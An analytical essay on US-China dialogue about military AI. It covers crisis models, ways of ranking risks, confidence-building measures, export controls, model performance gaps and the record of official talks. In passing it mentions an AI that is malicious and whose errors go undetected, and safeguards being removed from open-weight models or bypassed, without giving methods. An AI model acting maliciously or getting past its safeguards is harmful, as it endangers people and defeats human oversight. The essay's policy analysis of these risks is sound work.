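The American team defines catastrophic and existential risks using numerical thresholds. A risk is catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's people, or immediately put at least 50% of its infrastructure or livable environment out of use, even temporarily. An existential risk meets the same thresholds for the whole world.

"Existential" here covers more than extinction, which is what the word suggests to most people who write about AI risk. A computer failure that shut down half the world's infrastructure for a day would qualify, even if nobody died. The national thresholds also give odd results. An event that permanently harmed 60 million Americans would fall below the 20% threshold, while one that permanently harmed 80,000 Icelanders would exceed it.

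For these thresholds, the team drew on Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith's history of American defence planning in the 1960s. Pentagon planners then used similar percentages to judge how much destruction the United States had to be able to threaten to deter the Soviet Union. The thresholds suit a nuclear war better than an AI system that gradually escapes human control, which might do no measurable damage until it was too late to stop it.

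In a September 2025 essay on the Tsinghua CISS website, Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese glossary group, argued that nobody can prove which danger from AI is the greatest, so assessing the risks becomes "strategic gamesmanship". In Dong's view, American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models presents US companies both as the source of the danger and as essential partners in controlling it. The American glossary is a poor example of this, since its definition does not mention AI. But the wording still matters because a Chinese official who shares Dong's suspicion may hear "existential" as a bid for American leadership, or as a prediction of extinction, when the speaker means neither.

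### Sisson's model of a crisis

The American terms from March 2025 include "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Such a crisis can begin with a technical chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. It can also begin when a government uses an AI-powered weapon, if governments can no longer tell which of their own moves will escalate the conflict or whether the other side's moves are deliberate.

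Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* develops the same two sources into a fuller model. The essay dates from July 2025 or later, because Xiao Qian's reply, published with it, quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released that month. Sisson is mainly concerned with harm to civilians. She distinguishes governance, which makes crises less likely, from preparedness, which limits their damage, and concentrates on governance.

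A crisis in the model has four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Three kinds of technical failure can initiate one:

- an error in the AI model that people can identify;
- an error that they cannot identify, because the model's workings are opaque or the AI is malicious;
- an accidental distortion of signals by natural causes, including ones in space.

A government can also start a crisis by disrupting or destroying something with an AI-enabled system, whether on purpose or through an accident or unauthorised act. Disruption includes corrupting data or flooding a network, and destruction can be carried out physically or by cyberattack.

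Suppose a solar storm distorts the signals that guide an armed patrol drone (initiation). The drone strays and fires on a ship (action), and sailors die (effect). The country that owns the ship must then choose a response, though it saw only the action and a malfunction can look exactly like an attack. It can limit the damage, fight the force it holds responsible or retaliate more widely. If it responds with AI-enabled weapons, they can also fail and start a second crisis within the first. This feedback is the most useful part of the model because it shows why rules about how countries respond can matter as much as rules about drones.

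### Three ways to rank the dangers

Governments cannot regulate everything at once, so Sisson wants them to agree first on how to set priorities. She offers three methods. The first ranks dangers by risk, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by its seriousness. The second counts the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis. The third is based on how soon a technology will be ready for military use.

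The methods can give quite different answers. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Danger | Chance per year | Seriousness | Risk | Scenarios | Ready for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone misidentifies a target | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 12 | Now |
| Cyber tool spreads out of control | 4% | 10 | 0.4 | 20 | In 2 years |
| AI gives a false nuclear warning | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 3 | In 8 years |

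Ranked by risk, the false nuclear warning comes first. By number of scenarios the cyber tool does, and by nearness the drone does.

The ranking by risk also depends heavily on the probabilities assumed. If the chance of a false nuclear warning is 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%, that crisis's risk falls from 1.0 to 0.1 and it drops from first place to last. Nobody has the data to tell those two probabilities apart. Sisson concedes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities, even for broad categories of crisis.

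Sisson's other methods avoid that problem but have their own. She notes that people cannot foresee every scenario, and the count also depends on how finely they divide them. An analyst who lists misidentified ships, aircraft and trucks separately, instead of as one scenario, triples the drone's score without adding any information. Ranking dangers by how soon they could arise relies on forecasts of technical progress, which need constant updating. It also puts off the distant dangers, though governments may find it easiest to agree on a ban before any army depends on the technology. Sisson says governments could combine methods or give extra weight to severity, and that there is no basis for expecting one ranking to work better than another.

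### Kahl's objection and his list of measures

Colin Kahl welcomed the framework but doubted that agreeing on priorities would be the hardest part. Past arms control has struggled most where military and civilian uses of a technology look alike. The same AI software can run in civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell even a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Satellites cannot photograph software as they can missile silos, and inspections close enough to settle the question might expose weaknesses or help spies, so each side has a reason to refuse them.

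Kahl therefore proposed "no-regrets" steps that do not depend on a verifiable limit. Most are confidence-building measures, which lower the chance of one state misreading another:

- a joint classification of failures and incidents, sorted by Sisson's three methods;
- shared definitions of dangerous actions, such as intentional disruption;
- an exchange of principles for testing military AI, and of the ways each side documents it, without sharing code;
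- advance notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms, and reports afterwards on the safety lessons;
- standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects;
- a promise not to fake or manipulate official communications with AI, plus agreed ways to verify texts and voices;
- a pledge that a human must authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as aircraft interceptions;
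- a second nuclear pledge, to supplement the one from Lima, that neither country will use AI to interfere with the systems through which the other commands its nuclear forces.

Kahl's own objection applies to some of these more than others. Verifying messages looks strongest, since a procedure that exposes a fake voice works even if the other side cannot be trusted. The pledge on peacetime encounters is much harder to check, because a pilot who sees a drone hold its fire cannot know whether a person or a program made the decision. The last pledge would rule out interference by AI but not the same interference by human hackers, and the victim might be unable to tell which had occurred.

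The glossaries' different definitions of transparency could complicate the exchange on testing. Both define it as making information about an AI system available or understandable, but the Chinese entry adds that transparency must not harm national interests. American officials would probably insist on the same exception in practice. Either government could use the exception to withhold the information the other most wanted.

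### Sun Chenghao on rankings and human control

Sun Chenghao of CISS preferred a hybrid ranking, dealing first with the technologies closest to use and monitoring the less mature ones in case they advance suddenly. With the invented figures above, that would mean rules for the drone now and close monitoring of the other two. Sun also suggested logging cases in which a system's decisions differ sharply from what its operators expected. If the armed forces were willing to share these logs, they might eventually supply some of the evidence on failure rates needed to rank technologies by risk.

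Sun's more original point was that governments should be able to demonstrate the human control they claim. In many systems that nominally have such control, Sun wrote, the person gives only formal approval and has little chance to intervene. This brings Sun close to the American definition of meaningful human control and fills a gap in the Chinese one, under which a two-second approval counts as control.

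Sun would require human oversight of nuclear command and of target identification in lethal operations. A human "in the loop" must approve an action, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can stop it, and Sun would accept either. A nuclear launch system with a human only on the loop would hardly satisfy the Lima pledge, because it would fire unless someone stopped it in time. Sun would let some surveillance and logistics systems run with no human in the loop, because they do not directly cause deaths. But a false nuclear warning would come from that kind of system, so the exemption needs a limit.

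### Xiao Qian on the security dilemma, and Sisson's answer

Xiao Qian thought the obstacle was the relationship between the two countries. She used the idea of the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. In a security dilemma, a state arms itself for protection, its rival feels less safe and does the same, and both end up less secure. Washington presents its technology restrictions as protecting national security, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back China's development. Xiao considers rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". She would start with less sensitive work, such as sharing safety principles and helping developing countries use AI.

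This is too strict as a general rule. Her own example, the Lima pledge, came at a time of deep distrust, and several of Kahl's measures are useful because the two sides do not trust each other. Xiao is more persuasive on measures that need openness, such as sharing safety test results, which a suspicious government will keep to itself.

Xiao and Sun both called for "red lines", but they meant different things. Sun wanted every major power to forbid certain military uses of AI. Xiao used the phrase for areas too sensitive for cooperation, and wanted governments to define these clearly and stop expanding them. A proposal to "agree on red lines" could therefore mean banning certain weapons or listing the subjects the two sides will not discuss. The American glossary has no entry for the phrase.

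In a closing comment, Sisson accepted that her model leaves out the technical detail and the politics, and said she had not set out to prove or predict anything. In her view, most discussion of military AI is either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to guide them, and a simple structure could help people from both countries prepare "when the time is right". This modest defence gives officials no reason to choose one ranking over another. The model may be most useful as an exercise in which each delegation fills in the same table separately, to see whether they disagree about the probabilities, the seriousness of the harm or the method of ranking.

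## Commentary and forecasts on the AI race, export controls and official talks

Brookings scholars have also publicly debated whether the United States should try to hold back China's AI industry and what the two governments should discuss when they meet. Readers can compare many of their claims and forecasts with later events.

### Sisson in 2022 and 2025

Melanie Sisson wrote about competition with China well before she published her model of military crises. In September 2022, she co-wrote a policy brief with Chris Meserole, who helped set up the Tsinghua dialogue, and three others. The brief, *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China* (Brandt, Kreps and colleagues, 2022), warned that China could outpace the United States and its allies in AI research and in setting technical standards. Most of its proposals were meant to strengthen the United States. They included better data on the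 technology workforce, more American effort in standards bodies, funding for new kinds of computing, and a three-month reserve of chips in case supplies from Taiwan were cut off.

They thought Washington's trade policy had been mostly defensive, relying on sanctions and limits on exports and investment. This reduced American companies' sales and growth and raised prices for consumers. They still called it "sensible" to keep export controls that were "tailored to advanced military technologies". A week later, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips. These chips can train both chatbots and targeting systems, so supporters and opponents of the new rules could both have quoted that sentence.

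Sisson's essay in the 2025 Brookings collection is more sceptical. In 2022, she and her co-authors worried about the harm export controls did to Americans. By 2025, she doubted that controls could do much to China. DeepSeek had trained its model under the restrictions, and she took its success as a warning that such measures have limits. She also thought that the 2022 controls had pushed an already worsening relationship "over a cliff", but that further controls would do much less damage because China had adjusted to them. Events in 2025 loosely fit this view, since Trump and Xi still met in October after Washington restricted another Nvidia chip in April.

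She still advised the United States to invest in its own industry, infrastructure and talent, and to talk to China about military AI. The US government did not consistently follow her advice to invest. The 2022 brief included a forecast that the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, would grow from $9 billion to more than $19 billion by 2027. But in the 2025 collection, Nicol Turner Lee reported that cuts to the foundation had reduced its computer science funding by 31%.

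### Hass's case against the race

Ryan Hass goes further in the same collection. He argues that the United States cannot control the pace of China's technological progress, so the two countries will be "running side-by-side" in AI and neither is likely to gain a decisive edge. China has many engineers, produces four times as many science and engineering graduates a year as the United States, and can direct vast state resources to AI.

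Hass thinks the export controls failed in two ways. First, they did not throttle China's progress, and they set off a national campaign to do without American products. He concedes China wanted self-reliance long before 2022, but says the campaign has since become larger and faster. Second, the controls used up leverage, because if Washington had kept allowing chip sales, it could have threatened to end them when it most needed to deter Beijing, for example from attacking Taiwan.

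He hoped that Trump, as an outsider to the national security establishment, would change how Americans think about the competition. That forecast was half right, because the administration's AI Action Plan still described a race to be won but its chip policy loosened. According to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), the administration banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, in April 2025, reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences in August.

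### How large is the gap?

Hass's main evidence is that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3% in 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These figures match Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which gives 9.26% for January 2024 and 1.70% for February 2025. The figures come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, producing ratings like those used in chess. In February 2025 the top American model was rated 1,385 and the top Chinese model 1,362.

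A percentage is a poor way to express that difference because the rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would nearly halve the percentage without changing anything about the models. The share of votes the American model would be expected to win against the Chinese one, ignoring ties, is more informative. The last column below estimates that share from the rating gap, using the standard chess formula. The 2026 figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026).

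| Date | American lead in rating | Expected votes for the American model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 9.26% | 65 |
| February 2025 | 1.70% | 53 |
| March 2026 | 2.7% | 56 |

The gap shrank a great deal, then widened slightly. Stanford HAI still describes it as "effectively closed", but also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the website. People's preferences between two answers may also be a poor guide to which model would be better at finding software flaws or working unsupervised for a week.

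Other test results in the 2025 Stanford report broadly support Hass. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a coding test. It fell less, from 13.5 to 8.1, on MMMU, which combines images and text. Some of this narrowing was inevitable, since a leader close to full marks has little room to improve.

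For late 2026, the best available measure is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, and the lag will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release. A Mozilla study put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Both measures exclude any models that American companies have built but not released.

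Hass's forecast has therefore held up fairly well for public models. Whether three or four months counts as "side-by-side" depends on how the leader uses the time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. It gave the model to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could protect their systems. A few months' lead may not matter much for a chatbot, but it can matter a lot when defenders are trying to fix a flaw before an attacker finds it.

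### The case for the controls

A shrinking gap does not show that the controls failed, because Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely without them. Defenders of the controls also say that critics judge them by the wrong standard. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a reply to an opinion piece, describes them as a "strategic speed bump" never meant to be a brick wall.

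There is good evidence that export controls slow Chinese AI development. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner quotes him and adds that DeepSeek later delayed a model because of persistent technical problems in training it on Chinese chips. The delay is stronger evidence than Liang's statement, since he has an interest in getting the bans lifted.

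In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan (2026) also says that the controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term by making large-scale computing harder to get. Chan adds that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, lack capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The lack of capital makes it hard to say how much of the computing shortage is due to the controls, and it seems at odds with Liang's remark about money.

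In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor argued that the chip shortage had forced Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods, so the controls might be accelerating China's progress. Chan writes that Chinese models often save computing power by activating only part of the network for each word or by storing their numbers less precisely. But American laboratories can read the published papers and apply the same techniques on many more chips. Scarcity may explain why a Chinese company found a method first, but that does not mean the company is better off with fewer chips.

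Chan also mentions three other ways around the shortage: smuggled chips, computers rented abroad, and distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. All three weaken the argument that DeepSeek's success shows controls are futile. A February 2025 article in The Wire China concludes that DeepSeek exploited gaps in the rules, including legal sales of chips that matched American performance, and that Washington should close them. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy, it helps a follower stay close much more than it helps it overtake.

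Hass's argument about self-reliance is better supported. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, notes that China has invested billions in its chip industry since 2014 (FDD (2025)). Hass had already conceded this, and Chan agrees with him that American restrictions put the effort into "high gear". Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023.

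Market share can exaggerate Chinese chipmakers' progress, because any Chinese chip gains share when Washington bans the alternative. Chan expects Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's best. China's factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so they must pass each wafer through older machines several times. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

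The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI laboratories and sped up Chinese chipmakers. Hass is right about the chipmakers but goes too far when he suggests that the overall effect on China's progress may have been the opposite of what Washington intended. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends mostly on timing. If the next few years of AI development matter far more than the decade after, a delay now is worth a stronger Chinese chip industry later. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* follows the same reasoning but assumes that the next few years are less decisive. It argues that there is no good case for the toughest controls unless AI will soon far surpass people. By the same argument, a reader who expects such AI within a few years should see a good case for them.

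The leverage argument is harder to test. Under the looser rules described in the same commentary, Washington approves sales case by case, caps them at half the volume sold to American customers and takes 25% of the price. No chips had shipped when the commentary appeared, partly because Beijing had not settled its own import rules. Washington can't easily threaten a buyer in so little hurry, which supports Hass. China also had leverage over Washington. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes Washington's softer line to fear of China's export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need.

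### Other dangers in the 2025 collection

Several contributors to the collection saw dangers beyond the contest between the two governments, and some considered them greater. Patricia Kim worried most about terrorists, rogue states and lone attackers. She argued that Washington and Beijing both have too much to lose from uncontrolled escalation, but these actors may not, and that AI is much easier to obtain and harder to monitor than enriched uranium. She proposed new coalitions, monitoring and export control frameworks to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

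Of the collection's forecasts, Kim's came closest to the official agenda. After the May 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors. However, most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and as Elham Tabassi notes in another essay, users can remove the safeguards from such models. A serious effort to keep capable models from rogue actors, as Kim proposes, would therefore restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, and Beijing might see it as another export control.

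Diana Fu argued that the United States may be more vulnerable to foreign interference than ever, because China and others can use AI to make convincing propaganda while Washington weakens the agencies that guard against it. Her point about the agencies is better supported than her point about AI, because her own examples suggest some caution about AI's role. She described Beijing's experiments with AI in American elections as restrained compared with Russia's, and said that its interference in Canada's 2019 and 2021 elections relied mainly on other methods. She called for state governments to regulate AI companies and fund groups that track disinformation, and for a habit of fact-checking like Taiwan's.

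Michael O'Hanlon wrote only about military uses of AI that would be feasible by 2030, namely sorting intelligence, managing battles and coordinating swarms of robots. He wrote that China might attack Taiwan, Okinawa or Guam with at least ten times the force of Iran's 2024 missile and drone attack on Israel. Human commanders probably could not assign interceptors to hundreds or thousands of incoming objects in time, so he considers AI indispensable for doing so. This conflicts with the Chinese glossary's idea of meaningful human control, which has a person confirm the target just before each strike. A rule that works for a single drone could make missile defence impossible, so negotiators would probably have to treat missile defence separately from attacks on people.

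Yingyi Ma and Ying Lin, the only contributors who wrote mainly about schools, thought American education could gain an advantage by cultivating creativity, if the country made good teaching and AI tools more widely available.

### What the technology scholars wrote

The Center for Technology Innovation published much less on China than the foreign policy scholars did. Darrell West did not contribute to the 2025 collection and seems to have written little on China in these years. Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the centre, looked at research ties with Sheehan and Meltzer in *Can Democracies Cooperate with China on AI Research?* (2023). They thought democracies would respond to China more effectively together than separately.

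The centre's scholars mostly wrote about regulation, companies and talent, and seldom about war. In a typical essay, Turner Lee wrote that cooperation with China seemed "far out of reach" and concentrated on threats to the US lead, such as cuts to research and the government's treatment of foreign students. The government revoked 1,800 student visas in April 2025 and then restored them. Villasenor, also affiliated with the centre, wrote about chip sales and efficiency. According to a disclosure in his essay, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft give Brookings unrestricted donations.

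In Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI* (2023), Mark MacCarthy proposed that Western governments learn from China's AI rules, which were already in force while theirs were still under discussion. China had decided to license companies that offer generative AI to the public, but not those that only do research. It had put one agency in charge and made service providers responsible for illegal content.

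MacCarthy recognised the main objection, which was that the rules also require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and that studying them in public could help legitimise censorship. He thought the lessons were worth that risk, but some of them had little evidence behind them. For example, he inferred that licensing need not favour large companies because three of China's first five licences went to start-ups. Five approvals in a few months were too few to show that, and they left out the companies that never applied. Britain invited China to its AI summit that November, but the official US–China talks that followed were about risk and rivalry, not how to write regulations.

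### Advice on official talks

Two months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold those talks, Hass and Graham Webster, a Stanford specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested an agenda in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They feared that "AI" was so broad a word that officials would end up reciting grievances, and proposed three topics:

- **Military uses.** The two sides could work towards common expectations for testing AI-enabled systems before fielding them, and agree that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons.
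- **Data sharing.** Experts could develop standards, vetted by both governments, for pooling data on subjects such as climate and disease without exposing sensitive information.
- **Labels for AI-generated content.** Both governments wanted these, and compatible systems would work better than separate national ones.

They advised leaving out export controls, on which the Biden administration would not compromise, and China's use of AI for domestic surveillance, on which Beijing would not compromise either.

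The Geneva meeting of May 2024 went much as they had feared. Each side complained about the other, and the Chinese raised the export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander blame mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

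Hass called the episode "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on a Brookings podcast in July 2026. He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Hass had left government seven years before the meeting, and he did not explain why nobody settled the agenda in advance. Poor preparation may not be the whole explanation, because Beijing may have understood the American agenda and still preferred to talk about chips, its main grievance. In that case, better groundwork would have exposed the disagreement earlier, and the meeting might not have happened.

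In July 2026, MacCarthy and Carl Schonander proposed a narrower plan based on the Geneva talks. They wanted government specialists to exchange information regularly on a few risks that both sides can treat as technical problems: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The specialists would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the dangers they find. Each delegation would combine senior officials with technical experts. The two sides would not trade concessions, and export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

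Others wanted more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who had worked on the nuclear principle, hoped for agreements that would place some limits on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas required more trust than existed, and offered the Lima pledge as a better model. In their view, each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the two negotiated only when and in what context to say so. Jake Sullivan, however, described about a year of bargaining over the sentence itself, which suggests that even parallel statements can be hard to negotiate.

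Their plan suits a period of deep distrust and would be useful even if China gave nothing in return. Chan notes that American government testers and others have found Chinese models worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. Anyone can download many of those models, so Americans would benefit if Chinese laboratories improved the safeguards. But the plan would do little about the military dangers that Webster and Hass put first, because exchanging testing methods does not restrict weapons.

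The governments' record on this advice is mixed:

| Advice | Who gave it | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm that only humans decide on nuclear launches | Webster and Hass | Affirmed it in Lima in November 2024 |
| Agree on testing of military AI, data sharing and content labels | Webster and Hass | Announced no agreement on any of them |
| Keep export controls out of the talks | Webster and Hass; MacCarthy and Schonander | China raised them in Geneva |
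| Work together against misuse by non-state actors | Kim; MacCarthy and Schonander | Bessent named this as an aim in May 2026 |
| Allow urgent contact between scheduled meetings | MacCarthy and Schonander | Washington announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 |

Policy can match advice without having been caused by it. Washington had been seeking a nuclear statement from China well before Webster and Hass recommended one, and Bessent spoke about non-state actors two months before MacCarthy and Schonander published their plan.
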